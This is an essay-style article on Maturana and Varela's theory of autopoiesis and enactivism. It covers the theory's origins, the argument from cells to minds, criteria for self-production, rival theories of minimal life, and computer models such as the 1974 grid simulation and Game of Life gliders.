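# Varela's autopoiesis and the enactive account of agency and mind

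## The origin of the theory and what it claims about mind

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", is a theory of what makes a thing alive. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) and Francisco Varela (1946–2001), developed it in Santiago around 1970. They defined a living thing as a system that keeps producing its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Varela and others later built a theory of mind, called the enactive approach or enactivism, partly on this biology. Enactivists of this school hold that perceiving, acting and thinking grow out of what a single cell does to keep itself alive. They therefore see the mind as something a living body does, and think that describing the brain as a computer leaves out what matters most.

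### The question in Santiago

Maturana was already known for his research on vision. He wrote "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), a classic of neurophysiology, with Jerome Lettvin, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In 1960 he took a post at the University of Chile's medical school, where his duties included teaching general biology. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he recalled that his students always asked what began when life began and has stayed the same in every generation since.

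He had no answer that satisfied them. He could list properties such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but to know that the list was complete he would already have to know what a living thing is, which was what he wanted the list to tell him. A mule, for example, is alive but cannot reproduce. Natural selection did not help either, because the students wanted to know what stays constant in living things while selection acts on them.

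Maturana stopped asking which properties living things share and instead asked what relations must hold among a system's parts for the system to be alive. He allowed the answer to mention the parts and how they act on their neighbours, but not what any part is for.

Maturana's frog papers had assumed that the eye conveys information about an outside world. From 1964 he and his colleagues studied colour vision in pigeons, and the assumption failed. Many scenes with quite different mixtures of light look the same colour, and the group could find no mapping from the coloured world to the activity of the nervous system that explained what people see. They tried instead to correlate retinal activity with the colours an observer reports, treating the light only as a trigger. By Maturana's account, this recovered the whole range of colour experience. He drew the much broader conclusion that the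 nervous system works as a closed network in which nothing distinguishes perception from hallucination. The colour result alone cannot support that conclusion, but it explains why his theory of cells included a theory of mind. By 1969, when he spoke at a Chicago symposium on the anthropology of cognition, Maturana had decided that his two questions had one answer: "living as a process is a process of cognition". He used "cognition" very broadly, to mean effective conduct by any organism, with or without a nervous system.

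Varela, once Maturana's student, came back to Santiago in 1970 with a Harvard doctorate on insect eyes. He told Maturana that if a circular organisation is enough to characterise living things, it should be possible to state it more formally. Maturana wanted a complete description in words first, and they set about writing one. Neither of them liked the phrase "circular organisation". Maturana thought of the replacement, "autopoiesis", while a friend was explaining an essay on Don Quixote, who has to choose between *praxis*, the path of arms, and *poiesis*, the path of letters and creation.

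Sources disagree about when the resulting book, *De máquinas y seres vivos*, came out. The copyright page of the English edition gives 1972, the year Maturana says he and Varela wrote it. The Library of Congress call number for the first edition ends in 1973, and *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, an article in a University of Chile journal, also gives 1973. They probably wrote the book in 1972 and published it in 1973. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe then published a short version in English, *Autopoiesis* (1974), with a computer simulation of a minimal case.

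### Organisation and structure

Maturana later thought that the first book had not strictly distinguished "organisation" from "structure", and he defined both terms in the 1980 introduction. A thing's organisation is the set of relations among its components that makes it a thing of its kind. Its structure is the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations among them.

A bicycle has two wheels in line in a frame, handlebars that turn the front wheel and pedals that drive the back one. That arrangement is its organisation, and anything that has it is a bicycle, whether it is made of steel or bamboo. The structure is the particular bicycle, including its rust and bent spoke. New tyres change the bicycle's structure but not its organisation. Sawing the frame in half destroys the organisation, even though every atom is still there. An observer can also pick out more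 than one organisation in the same structure. The bicycle is also a chain drive, for example, and remains one without its front wheel.

A thing can change its structure in response to its surroundings while keeping its organisation, as a leather saddle slowly takes the shape of its rider. Maturana called this structural coupling, and he did not think it was unique to living things. Living things are unique in the organisation they keep through these changes. A factory makes a bicycle's parts, whereas a cell makes its own and constantly replaces its molecules. The cell's structure keeps changing, but the cell lives for as long as its organisation lasts.

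### From cells to minds

Varela left Chile after the military coup of 1973. He finished his next book in Manhattan in 1978, as a guest of the Lindisfarne Association, an institute founded by the parents of Evan Thompson, then a teenager. The book, *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (Varela, 1979), extended the idea beyond the cell. Without this extension, the theory would have had little application to brains. A nervous system or an immune system is not a cell with a membrane, but Varela thought that it resembles one in an important respect, because each process in its network depends on others and supports others in turn. He called any system that maintains itself as a unit in this way autonomous, and counted self-producing cells as one case among several.

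Thompson became a philosopher, and he and Varela began writing *The Embodied Mind* in Paris in the summer of 1986, according to his blog post for the revised edition, *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction*. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch joined them in 1989, and the book came out in 1991. Most cognitive scientists then thought of the mind as a computer that manipulates inner symbols standing for things outside. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction*, describe how this approach handled movement and perceptual recognition badly, while neural networks and Rodney Brooks's simple robots made other approaches look attractive. Varela, Thompson and Rosch offered "enaction" as the alternative. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, quotes their original definition of it as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world".

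That phrase has puzzled many readers. It means that what there is for an animal to perceive depends partly on the animal's build and on what it does, not that animals make rocks and trees by thinking of them. Colour was one of the main examples in the 1991 book, because species differ so much in the colours they can tell apart.

The book that launched enactivism does not feature the theory's best-known biological example, a bacterium for which sugar counts as food. Ward and colleagues trace the example to Varela's other work. *Mind in Life* (Thompson, 2007) made the cell central again. It began as a sequel that Thompson and Varela planned together in 1994, just after Varela learned that he had hepatitis C. Varela died in 2001, and Thompson eventually rewrote the whole book alone. It argues that life and mind are continuous, because the organisation distinctive of minds is an enriched version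 of the organisation that all living things have.

By the end of his life, Varela had come to disagree with Maturana about whether living systems have purposes. Their first book describes living systems as purposeless, and in 1980 Maturana still called notions of purpose and function unnecessary and misleading. Varela's late essay with Andreas Weber (2002) says that organisms have purposes of their own. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, finds it strange that Varela never mentioned this reversal in the essay, let alone explained it. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, think the older position is internally consistent and the enactive one contains a tension.

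"Enactivism" has since become the name of several programmes. Sensorimotor enactivism, developed by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, is a theory of perception on which seeing consists in a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as you move. Radical enactivists deny that mental representations have a place in explaining cognition, or at least its basic forms. In *REC*, Hutto (2017) wants to correct the other enactivisms along these lines and unite them against classical cognitive science. Neither view requires a position on cells or metabolism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo in the line that develops the original 1991 formulation, and in The Brains Blog's *The Enactive Approach* Thompson says the concept of autonomy distinguishes that line. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, regard all these approaches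 as useful hints about where to look, but too abstract to yield predictions. That seems fair to the slogans, but it is less fair to the argument behind the autopoietic version, which has steps that one can check.

### Realisation and functionalism

The enactive account is partly an argument against functionalism, which is easier to explain once the term "realise" is clear. A kitchen timer is a timer because you can set it and it rings when the time is up. In an old one, keeping time consists entirely of the turning of a spring and some gears, so the clockwork is said to realise the timer. In a phone, a chip running a few lines of code does the same job. Philosophers likewise ask which physical processes realise remembering something or being in pain.

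Functionalists hold that anything can have a mind if its states have the right causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from damage and leads to wincing and avoidance, so a system without neurons could be in pain. Thompson writes in *Mind in Life* that for functionalists who also think of the mind as a computer, "it is the software, not the hardware, that matters most".

Like functionalists, Maturana and Varela defined their subject by relations and allowed one organisation to occur in many structures, so they did not tie life to a list of chemicals. But a timer doesn't have to make its own gears and is still a timer after ten years in a drawer, whereas a cell disintegrates if it stops rebuilding itself for good. Enactivists think this difference matters to whether a thing has a mind, and functionalists generally disagree.

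### The argument in five links

Thompson's 2004 version of the argument goes from self-production to a self, from a self to a world that matters to it, and from there to cognition. Later enactivists gave norms and agency steps of their own, and feeling needs a further step again. With those put in, the chain runs:

1. Self-production makes an individual. A network of processes that produces its own parts and boundary thereby marks itself off from everything else.
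2. An individual that can fail has norms. If self-production stops, the system ceases to exist, so some conditions are better for it and others worse.
3. Regulation by those norms is agency. A system acts when it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings so as to keep itself going.
4. Agency is the basis of cognition. Perceiving and knowing are at bottom ways of guiding such action.
5. Cognition of some living kind is the basis of experience. There is something it feels like to be certain creatures because of how their living bodies carry out cognition.

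One can accept or refuse each link separately, and people do.

A critic of link 1 can say that scientists choose which processes to look at, so what counts as an "individual" depends on the observer. Thompson replies on The Brains Blog that scientists do choose the processes, but they don't choose whether those processes depend on one another in a closed loop. He seems right about the loop, but it is a separate question whether a closed loop deserves to be called an individual.

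Maturana accepted link 1, but his doubts about purpose count against link 2. Suppose component A acts on B, B then acts on C, and less of D gets made. An observer of the whole system may say that A "controls" D, but each component acts only on its neighbours, and control is part of the observer's description. "Better" and "worse" seem to belong to that description too. Even someone who grants the norms can doubt link 3, because a thing can be badly off without doing anything about it, so agency will need some extra condition.

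Link 4 has met two main objections. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that calling all life cognitive confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson answered that an organism must be adapted to stay alive, and that cognition is the activity that keeps it adapted. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who defends computational theories of mind, argued in the comments on The Brains Blog that animals deal with their surroundings so well because they build internal models of them, and that an internal model is a representation. Thompson called this vacuous until somebody explains how a brain state comes to mean anything. Piccinini replied that a neural state represents a fact if it carries information about that fact and has the function of doing so in order to guide behaviour. Thompson said he found the appeal to function problematic, and the exchange ended there. Piccinini's definition answers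 the charge of vacuity unless Thompson can justify his doubts about function.

Enactivists disagree about link 5. The biologist Lynn Margulis wrote about conscious cells. In 2004, Thompson thought that consciousness probably requires a nervous system and that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings without feeling anything.

Rejecting one link does not refute the later ones. Someone might believe that only living things feel and still reject the argument from norms and agency. The word "basis" in links 4 and 5 is also ambiguous. It can mean that agency is sufficient for cognition, in which case bacteria have cognition, or only that agency is necessary for it. When Thompson writes "Where there is life there is mind", he is claiming that life is sufficient for mind. The conclusion that a computer has no mind requires the claim that life is necessary for mind, and a good argument for either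 claim may not support the other.

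## How a living cell produces itself

The steps from cells to minds depend on a living cell doing something definite that a stone does not. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, divides scientific answers to "What is life?" into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics. Ingredients alone are not enough for life, since a freshly killed bacterium still contains nearly all of them. Instead of giving either kind of list, Maturana and Varela proposed that everything alive is autopoietic and that any autopoietic physical system is alive.

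### The definition, traced through a bacterium

In their definition, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Two further clauses say what those components must do:

1. Through their interactions, they keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the network a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by settling where it runs and where it stops.

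The gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow in water that contains glucose and a few salts. Proteins in its membrane bring the glucose in. Enzymes break some of it down to release energy and turn the rest into building blocks such as amino acids and fatty acids. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, string the amino acids together into proteins. These include the enzymes that make the amino acids and the protein parts of the ribosomes, which is the regeneration described in clause 1.

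Other enzymes turn the fatty acids into lipids, which slot into the membrane. Without a membrane, the enzymes and building blocks would drift apart in the water and the reactions would stop. So the membrane of clause 2 makes possible the reactions that supply and repair it. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) argues that a bacterium counts as an individual because of this mutual dependence.

DNA has no special status in this account. It helps determine which proteins the cell makes, and proteins in turn copy and repair the DNA. Maturana and Varela called it misleading to say that DNA "codes" for anything, because codes belong to people who design and communicate. This claim seems stronger than they needed. A biologist who says that a gene codes for a protein may mean only that the gene's sequence determines the protein's, which is true and consistent with DNA and proteins depending on each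 other.

### Closed and open at once

Varela based his idea of autonomy on the mutual dependence of processes, which enactivists call operational closure. Closure does not mean isolation, though the word misleads people, and Varela calls that reading nonsense. A sealed bacterium would soon run out of energy and die.

The psychologist Jean Piaget had already written down how the two fit together in 1967. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, think his scheme is closer to autopoiesis than anything else of the period:

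(A × A′) → (B × B′) → (C × C′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

The plain letters are parts of the organism, and the letters with a dash are the outside materials that maintain them. The arrows lead back to where they start, so the order is closed, but something enters from the surroundings at every step. Closure refers to how the processes depend on one another, and openness refers to the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings. A cell needs both, and it obeys the laws of thermodynamics like everything else.

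Bich and Arnellos also distinguish two kinds of loop that the literature often conflates. In a nervous system, activity in some neurons changes the activity of others, and the effects stay within the network, but the neurons do not produce each other by firing. In a cell, you can trace the production of each component to other components of the same cell. Bich and Arnellos reserve the term "organisational closure" for this stronger kind, which autopoiesis requires. Varela's broader idea of autonomy requires only the weaker kind, so he could apply it to brains.

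### The six-point key

The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe contains a key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, lays it out as a flow chart, in which you stop at the first condition that a candidate fails:

1. You can identify the thing's boundary by interacting with it.
2. It has components.
3. It works mechanistically: the components' properties allow them to stand in relations that determine how they interact and change.
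4. The boundary's components form it through their own preferences for certain neighbours, so that the observer is not the one drawing the line.
5. The system's components produce the boundary's components, either from earlier components or from material that has come in through the boundary.
6. They produce all the other components too. A component made elsewhere is admissible only if it is permanent and necessary for producing others.

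*E. coli* meets the criteria for autopoiesis. Its lipids form a membrane because one end of each molecule avoids water, which satisfies point 4, and its own enzymes make the lipids and nearly everything else in the cell. Point 6 makes an exception for necessary components that the system does not produce. This more or less covers magnesium, which ribosomes need but no cell can make. The exception also allows the 1974 computer model to qualify, although nothing in the model produces its catalyst.

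A virus particle gets as far as point 4, because its coat proteins fit together by themselves. It fails at point 5, because the ribosomes of an infected cell made those proteins. The infected cell may well pass, and someone could argue that this whole cell is the real virus and the particle is more like a seed. But the host built the cell's ribosomes and membrane, so the cell seems to pass because of the host.

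A salt crystal also has a boundary that forms through the attraction between its parts. It fails at point 5 as well, though less clearly. Under the key, a system can produce components by coupling material from outside, and a growing crystal does couple ions from the brine. But the material has to enter through the boundary, and the ions settle on the outside. They were also the same ions before they joined. Maturana and Varela had a simpler reason for excluding crystals. Something is a crystal because of where its parts sit, but a cell's organisation lies in how its parts are made, so a record of where every molecule was at one instant would not capture it.

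The candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and its reactions produce many of the short-lived molecules that sustain the burning, so it keeps itself going. It probably fails at point 4, because its edge is where wax vapour moving out meets oxygen moving in, and the molecules there don't hold one another in place. If a reaction front does count as a boundary, the flame fails at point 6, because it needs the wick and burns it without making more. Flames still come close enough to passing that critics also use them to argue against the claim that self-maintenance gives a thing purposes.

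Maturana and Varela call a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself, as a car factory does. The factory fails point 4 because builders put its walls where an architect wanted them. Even without point 4, it would fail point 5 because it did not make its own bricks.

The company that owns the factory is a more contentious case. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, argued in a preface to the same book that firms, universities and whole countries are autopoietic because they survive while everything about them changes. He accepted that they must then be alive, which he admitted "certainly sounds odd". But surviving change is not enough to satisfy the key, and a firm hires its employees rather than producing them. Beer could reply that a firm consists of roles and decisions, which do produce one another. That loop would not be made of physical parts, however, and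 Maturana and Varela counted only physical autopoietic systems as living.

### What the surroundings can do to a cell

Penicillin kills many growing bacteria by blocking the construction of their cell walls, but it does nothing to mycoplasmas, which are bacteria without walls. The drug's effect depends on the structure of the cell. Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, generalised this point, arguing that an outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's own structure determines which change it will be. Enactivists call this structural determinism. Maturana calls the event a perturbation if the resulting change leaves the system's organisation intact. If the organisation is lost, the system disintegrates.

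Outside events cannot fully specify what a system does, whether the system is a bicycle or a bacterium. Maturana argued for this by supposing the opposite. If outside events did fully specify what systems do, all systems would respond identically to the same event, and no scientist could tell them apart. The argument shows that surroundings don't fully determine what any distinguishable system does, but not that they contribute nothing specific. It therefore doesn't justify Maturana's conclusion that talk of information passing into a system is at best metaphorical. How a cell responds depends on both its structure and what reaches it from outside.

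Structural determinism also explains Maturana and Varela's peculiar claim that autopoietic machines "do not have inputs or outputs". They meant that input and output are roles an observer assigns when treating the cell as part of something larger, as a brewer does with yeast. They did not deny that glucose enters the cell.

Structural coupling can change how a cell responds to the same thing later. When *E. coli* meets lactose, the sugar in milk, it starts making more of the protein that lets lactose in, so the next lactose it meets has a larger effect. The coupling often runs both ways, since bacteria that ferment lactose also make their surroundings acidic. Maturana describes repeated encounters with the surroundings as selecting a structure that can go on operating there, and gives bone as an example. The body constantly breaks down and rebuilds the thin plates inside a bone. It preferentially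 removes plates that carry no load, so the remaining ones come to follow the lines of stress. This explains the alignment without assuming that the bone contains a picture of the forces on it.

Maturana concluded that adaptation is trivial, because any organism still alive is to that extent adapted to where it lives. But biologists also care whether a living bacterium is thriving or starving, and structural coupling by itself does not distinguish the two.

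### Parts that run down

Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition, precariousness, that the early texts had not spelled out. In his 2009 definition, as quoted by Bich and Arnellos, a process is precarious if it would run down or stop without the rest of the network "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". The last phrase means that physical conditions such as temperature and water stay the same while only the other processes are taken away. Without that restriction, every process would count as precarious, because heating it to a thousand degrees would stop it. Unlike the gears of the kitchen timer, a bacterium's proton gradient is precarious in this sense. The bacterium keeps more protons outside its membrane than inside and uses the difference to power much of its work. If the reactions that pump protons out stop, the difference leaks away even though nothing outside has disturbed it.

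Precariousness matters to a dispute over where the theory of autopoiesis came from. In the 1940s, the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a set of linked electrical units that stayed still until something disturbed them, then rewired themselves until they were stable again. Maturana and Varela called the cell a homeostatic machine that holds its own organisation constant. In 2010, Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that the early theory was therefore committed to Ashby's framework. On their reading, a robot that did nothing except repair itself when damaged could count as autopoietic.

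Bich and Arnellos reply that the two theories concern different things. Ashby started with a fixed set S of possible states and identified a machine's organisation with a function *f* that takes each state to the next one. The parts that carry out *f* stay as they are. In a cell, the process produces those parts, and they constantly degrade. A cell therefore has no resting condition to return to, and its organisation persists only because its structure keeps changing. The self-repairing robot is no counterexample, because its parts persist between accidents. They think "homeostatic" was an unfortunate word, and point out that when Maturana invoked Ashby's ideas in 1970 he was describing the nervous system.

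They are right that self-production has no counterpart in Ashby. It is less clear whether the original definition already includes precariousness, as they believe. The definition does require constant turnover, but a colony of steel robots could keep dismantling and rebuilding one another even if each would last for centuries when left alone. Such a colony would have turnover without precariousness, and nothing in the two clauses plainly excludes it. The chemistry of actual cells does exclude it, and Bich and Arnellos build that chemistry into the theory by insisting that any suitable components must behave as molecules do. They concede that Maturana and Varela never worked out the energetic side. It seems best to treat precariousness as a substantial addition, since later enactivists rely on it when they say that an organism has something at stake.

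### Why reproduction comes second

Biologists of the time mostly tried to explain life through heredity. Jacques Monod's *Le hasard et la nécessité* (1970) gave a central place to the faithful reproduction of the species' plan, and Maturana and Varela wrote partly against it. They argued that reproduction requires a unit to be reproduced, and evolution requires reproduction and variation, so an account of the living unit has to come before an account of reproduction or evolution.

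They also distinguished the reproduction of living things from processes that resemble it. A bacterium divides through the same process that maintains it, whereas a mint doesn't maintain itself by striking identical coins, nor a photocopier by copying pages. They suggested that the first reproduction might have been mere breakage, in which a self-producing droplet split into two pieces that both carried on. Droplets that broke more reliably would then have crowded out the others, since all were competing for the same raw materials.

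In their first book, Maturana and Varela called reproduction "historically secondary". By 1997, Varela claimed only that the unit comes first logically, and expressly gave up the claim that it came first in history. He was wise to do so, because although reproduction requires a unit, that unit needn't be autopoietic. Maturana and Varela themselves allowed that a lineage can evolve by copying, provided that each copy serves as the model for the next. Strands of RNA can evolve this way. Experimenters since the 1960s have evolved RNA in test tubes by supplying the enzyme that copies it, so it is quite possible that molecules evolved before anything produced itself.

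In the 1990s NASA adopted a working definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. This definition and autopoiesis both count bacteria as alive, and both exclude the RNA in the test tube, which does not sustain itself. They disagree about a droplet that maintained itself indefinitely but could never leave offspring with inherited variations, which Maturana and Varela would call alive and NASA would not. The sterile mule seems to favour autopoiesis, because it is alive but cannot reproduce, and no single animal evolves anyway. A defender of the NASA definition can answer that it applies to the kind of chemistry a mule embodies, and that only evolution explains how thousands of enzymes came to work together so well. This is a good answer about where organisms come from, but whether a given mule is alive now doesn't depend on its descendants. A theory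 of mind also needs an account of individuals, because perception happens in individual animals.

### Other theories of minimal life

Several other theories start from much the same loop, and each is more exact than autopoiesis about some part of it.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen asked what replaces a cell's enzymes when they wear out. In his (M,R) systems, short for metabolism and repair, metabolism is a function *f* that turns raw materials A into products B, and a repair function Φ turns products into a fresh *f*. But Φ must also be replaced, and adding a third function to do this would require a fourth. Rosen stopped this regress algebraically. If Φ is the only admissible repair function that turns a particular product *b* into *f*, then *b* and *f* together determine Φ, so the system already contains enough to recover it. Bich and Arnellos describe the result as closed with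 respect to what does the making and open with respect to materials. Rosen also used it to argue that there are limits to what computers can simulate. His model does not require the system to make a physical boundary.

Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist, devised the chemoton around the time Maturana and Varela were writing. It couples three chemical subsystems: a metabolic cycle, a membrane and a template molecule that gets copied. The cycle supplies materials to the other two, and copying the template releases something the membrane needs to grow, so the whole system grows and divides in step. Unlike Varela, Gánti included heredity in the basic design, and he specified reactions whose quantities can be calculated.

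In 1971, Stuart Kauffman introduced the idea of an autocatalytic set, a collection of chemicals whose members speed up one another's production until the set as a whole can reproduce itself. The idea plausibly explains how a loop might start. Maturana and Varela denied that it is enough, because the reactions stay together only if something else, such as a flask, contains them.

Kliska and Nehaniv (2024), in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, studied how much the container matters. They simulated branching webs of particles that feed on smaller particles around them. Every particle in a web touches the outside, so there is no interior and no membrane. They put two identical webs in the same space to see whether each remained a separate, self-producing thing. They began with an autocatalytic chemistry and blocked some of its reactions until the webs stayed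 distinct. They call what separates such webs a metabolic boundary. The distinct webs were less well suited to their simulated environment than the merely autocatalytic ones.

In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio used the idea of closure of constraints to specify more fully what should count as part of the loop. A constraint is something that changes how a process goes without being altered by it over the relevant period. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and ribosomes are constraints on the slower process of replacing it. A system has closure when each of its constraints depends on another for its production or upkeep and helps to sustain another in turn. This is a reason to count the enzyme as part of the bacterium and the glucose as only passing through. The candle lacks closure because the wick is a constraint on the burning,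 but no constraint that the flame maintains rebuilds the wick.

### Hard cases

Maturana and Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. Some ordinary cells make this hard to believe. A mature human red blood cell breaks down glucose and pumps ions for about four months, but it has lost its ribosomes and cannot make new proteins. By point 6 of the key, it is not autopoietic and so not alive. One can reasonably reply that it is only a component of a living animal, but this means that a working cell can fail a definition inspired by cells.

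Mycoplasmas take cholesterol from their hosts and fit it into their membranes, which raises the question of how much a cell has to make for itself. Kliska and Nehaniv quote a later definition that requires a system to produce only those components "whose internal production is necessary" to keep it operating. Mycoplasmas meet this definition, but what a cell needs to make depends on what its surroundings provide, so whether it meets the definition could depend on them too.

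When bacteria in a laboratory freezer get cold enough, all production stops, and by the original definition the relations of production vanish too. Yet many of the bacteria grow again after thawing. Either they died and came back to life, or a system can be alive because it is able to resume producing itself. The second explanation is surely better, but none of the definitions provides for it, and frozen parts that last for decades are hardly precarious.

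The wording of the boundary clause has also changed. In 1978 Maturana required the components to realise the network's boundaries, whereas in 1997 Varela required only that they make the network a distinguishable unit. Kliska and Nehaniv's webs could satisfy Varela's wording without satisfying Maturana's.

So the definition settles clear cases and gives good reasons for doing so, but there is no agreed rule for how much of itself a thing must make, or for how long it may stop making itself. This matters little for an argument that begins with *E. coli* in sugar water, but it would matter a lot for a machine that made some of its own parts.

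## Self-production in computer models and in the laboratory

An *E. coli* cell meets the definition of autopoiesis, but it contains thousands of kinds of molecule, too many to follow at once. Since 1974, researchers have tried to make much simpler systems that produce themselves, first in software and later from soap-like molecules. The software is useful because a programmer has to spell out every property the parts need for the system to satisfy the definition, but it cannot settle whether a simulated cell could itself be alive.

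### The 1974 model as an algorithm

The model by Varela, Maturana and Uribe runs on a grid. Each square is either a hole or holds one particle. Most particles are substrate, the raw material. A few are catalysts, which turn substrate into links. Links can join into chains, and a chain that closes on itself serves as a membrane. Three reactions do the work:

1. Composition: two substrate particles in neighbouring squares beside a catalyst fuse into one link and leave a hole. A catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
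2. Bonding: a link can bond to links in the eight squares around it. It can have two bonds at most, and they may not meet at less than 90 degrees.
3. Decay: at every step each link, bonded or free, has the same small chance of breaking down into substrate.

The particles also move at random. For each hole, the program picks one of the four squares beside it, and whatever is there moves in, unless it is a bonded link, which never moves. Free links and catalysts push substrate out of their way, and a catalyst can push free links too.

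Only substrate can get through a chain. If the model picks a bonded link next to a hole and substrate is directly behind that link, the substrate moves over the link into the hole. A closed chain therefore lets substrate in but keeps the catalyst and the finished links inside.

In one example, a closed chain of twelve links surrounds a space three squares wide and three high. The catalyst is in the middle and substrate fills the other eight squares. In the first step, the catalyst fuses the substrate directly above it with the substrate in the top right corner. This leaves a free link above the catalyst and a hole in the corner.

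In the second step, the wall link above the hole is selected, and a substrate particle from outside moves into the hole. The wall blocks the free link from moving up, so it stays put. The catalyst swaps places with the substrate on its left and makes a second link, which appears in the middle square, directly below the first.

Suppose the middle link of the right-hand wall decays. If the second link moves one square to the right, it touches both broken ends, and the two new bonds meet at exactly 90 degrees. The wall closes again, with a dent in it.

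Varela, Maturana and Uribe got a viable structure only when each link's chance of decay was below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, a wall of twelve links loses at least one link roughly once every nine steps. A longer wall breaks more often, but a single catalyst makes at most one link per step, so decay limits how big a cell can get.

### The missing rule

However, that repair would not have happened under the published rules. The second link would have bonded to the first as soon as it appeared, because both were free and adjacent. Neither could then have moved to the gap. As the catalyst went on working, the room would have filled with short chains that could not move.

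When McMullin (1997) tried to reprogram the model, he found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the results printed with it. Varela let him examine and publish the original FORTRAN code, and McMullin used it to identify an interaction that no description of the model had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) named it chain-based bond inhibition and found that the self-maintaining cells depend on it. In outline, free links do not bond to one another when they are beside a fully bonded link. In a small cell most free links are close to the wall, so they stay unbonded and can drift to any gap that opens in it.

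Part of the original claim still holds. McMullin and Varela's new program does produce cells that form spontaneously and persist, so a simple system of this general kind can maintain itself. But the 1974 paper also listed the properties that the components needed (specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay), in the hope that the list would guide chemists to suitable molecules. The list omitted a property that makes a link behave differently near a finished wall. This property is also rather convenient, since repair requires exactly that behaviour. The published version had other difficulties too. In designing the new program, McMullin (1997) essentially set the old algorithm aside and kept only its general reaction scheme.

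von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis that McMullin supervised, went further and denied that the original cell is autopoietic at all. One of his reasons is that when the wall breaks, the cell no longer has a closed boundary. Maturana and Varela allowed a living thing to change only through "uninterrupted autopoiesis", so on von Kamp's view the repaired cell is a new cell that has formed from the debris of the old one. This seems too strict. A tear in a real cell's membrane can reseal, and nobody thinks that the cell died in between.

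His other, better reason is that nothing in the model makes the catalyst, which makes all the links. Von Kamp suspects that the six-point key includes an exception for permanent components to let the model pass. The exception does little harm when it covers magnesium, one of a cell's thousands of ingredients, but without the catalyst the model would produce no links.

Von Kamp then wrote a version in which catalysts make more catalysts and new links push into a wall that stays closed. His cells grow and divide, and he accepted them as autopoietic, but he was not very impressed with them. He had designed every interaction for the one network he wanted, and he concluded that a completely contrived chemistry can satisfy the definition. Later work relies less on a prepared starting point. In the particle simulation of *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023),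 vesicles form from randomly scattered particles whose total number never changes, and they pass on their contents when they reproduce.

### A glider as a self-maintaining unit

Randall Beer looked for self-production in an existing system rather than designing a chemistry to produce a cell. He used the Game of Life, which John Conway had designed for other reasons. Every square of its grid is on or off. An on square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off square turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step.

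A glider is a pattern of five squares that are switched on. Three are in a row, the fourth is above the right-hand end of the row, and the fifth is diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal. The pattern has switched on new squares ahead of it and switched off old ones behind, without any square moving.

Beer first analysed the glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In a more formal version, Beer (2024), working with Connor McShaffrey and Thomas Gaul, treats the update rules as a physics and derives a kind of chemistry from them. A process takes in a three-by-three patch of squares and turns the middle square on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged for the next step. One process enables another if the middle square it produces is part of the patch that the other takes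 in at the next step.

If we draw an arrow from each process to the ones it enables, we get a map of which processes depend on which. For a glider, the map is a closed network. It includes the five on squares and a border of off squares, since the glider would not keep its shape without that border. Beer argues that the network satisfies "an interpretation of" self-production and of self-individuation, which correspond to the two clauses of the definition.

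The analysis makes some of Maturana's vaguer ideas calculable. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer sorts all the perturbations that the surrounding squares can cause into those that destroy a glider and those it survives. He then works out how the glider responds to each perturbation it survives. These responses make up its cognitive domain, in Maturana's very broad sense of "cognition". Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, recovers the glider's sixteen possible arrangements from the network of processes, and finds that the perturbations a glider survives fall into six classes. The glider's organisation determines what counts as its death, so nobody has to decide this separately.

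Whether a pattern in the Game of Life counts as self-producing depends heavily on interpretation. The game recalculates every square at every step, so even staying on counts as a process. Gaul draws the same kind of network for the block, a two-by-two group of squares that are on and never change if left alone. The block's processes also enable one another, but it seems odd to say that it produces itself. The glider is a more convincing case because the squares that make it up do get replaced. Both patterns still depend on a grid that never wears out.

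Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, used the glider to make the idea of precariousness more exact. They divide it into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. The glider as a whole is fragile. If you switch off the square furthest from its row of three, the other four turn into a stable, motionless ring of six squares within three steps. The glider's processes are fragile too, since each can occur only where earlier ones have left the right patch of squares.

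Thermodynamic fragility is harder to find in a glider because the Game of Life has no energy. A glider on an empty, endless grid would go on forever without food, whereas a bacterium in pure water would eventually run out of energy. The model is therefore useful for studying how processes depend on one another, but much less useful for studying an organism's need for energy.

### A search for sturdier patterns

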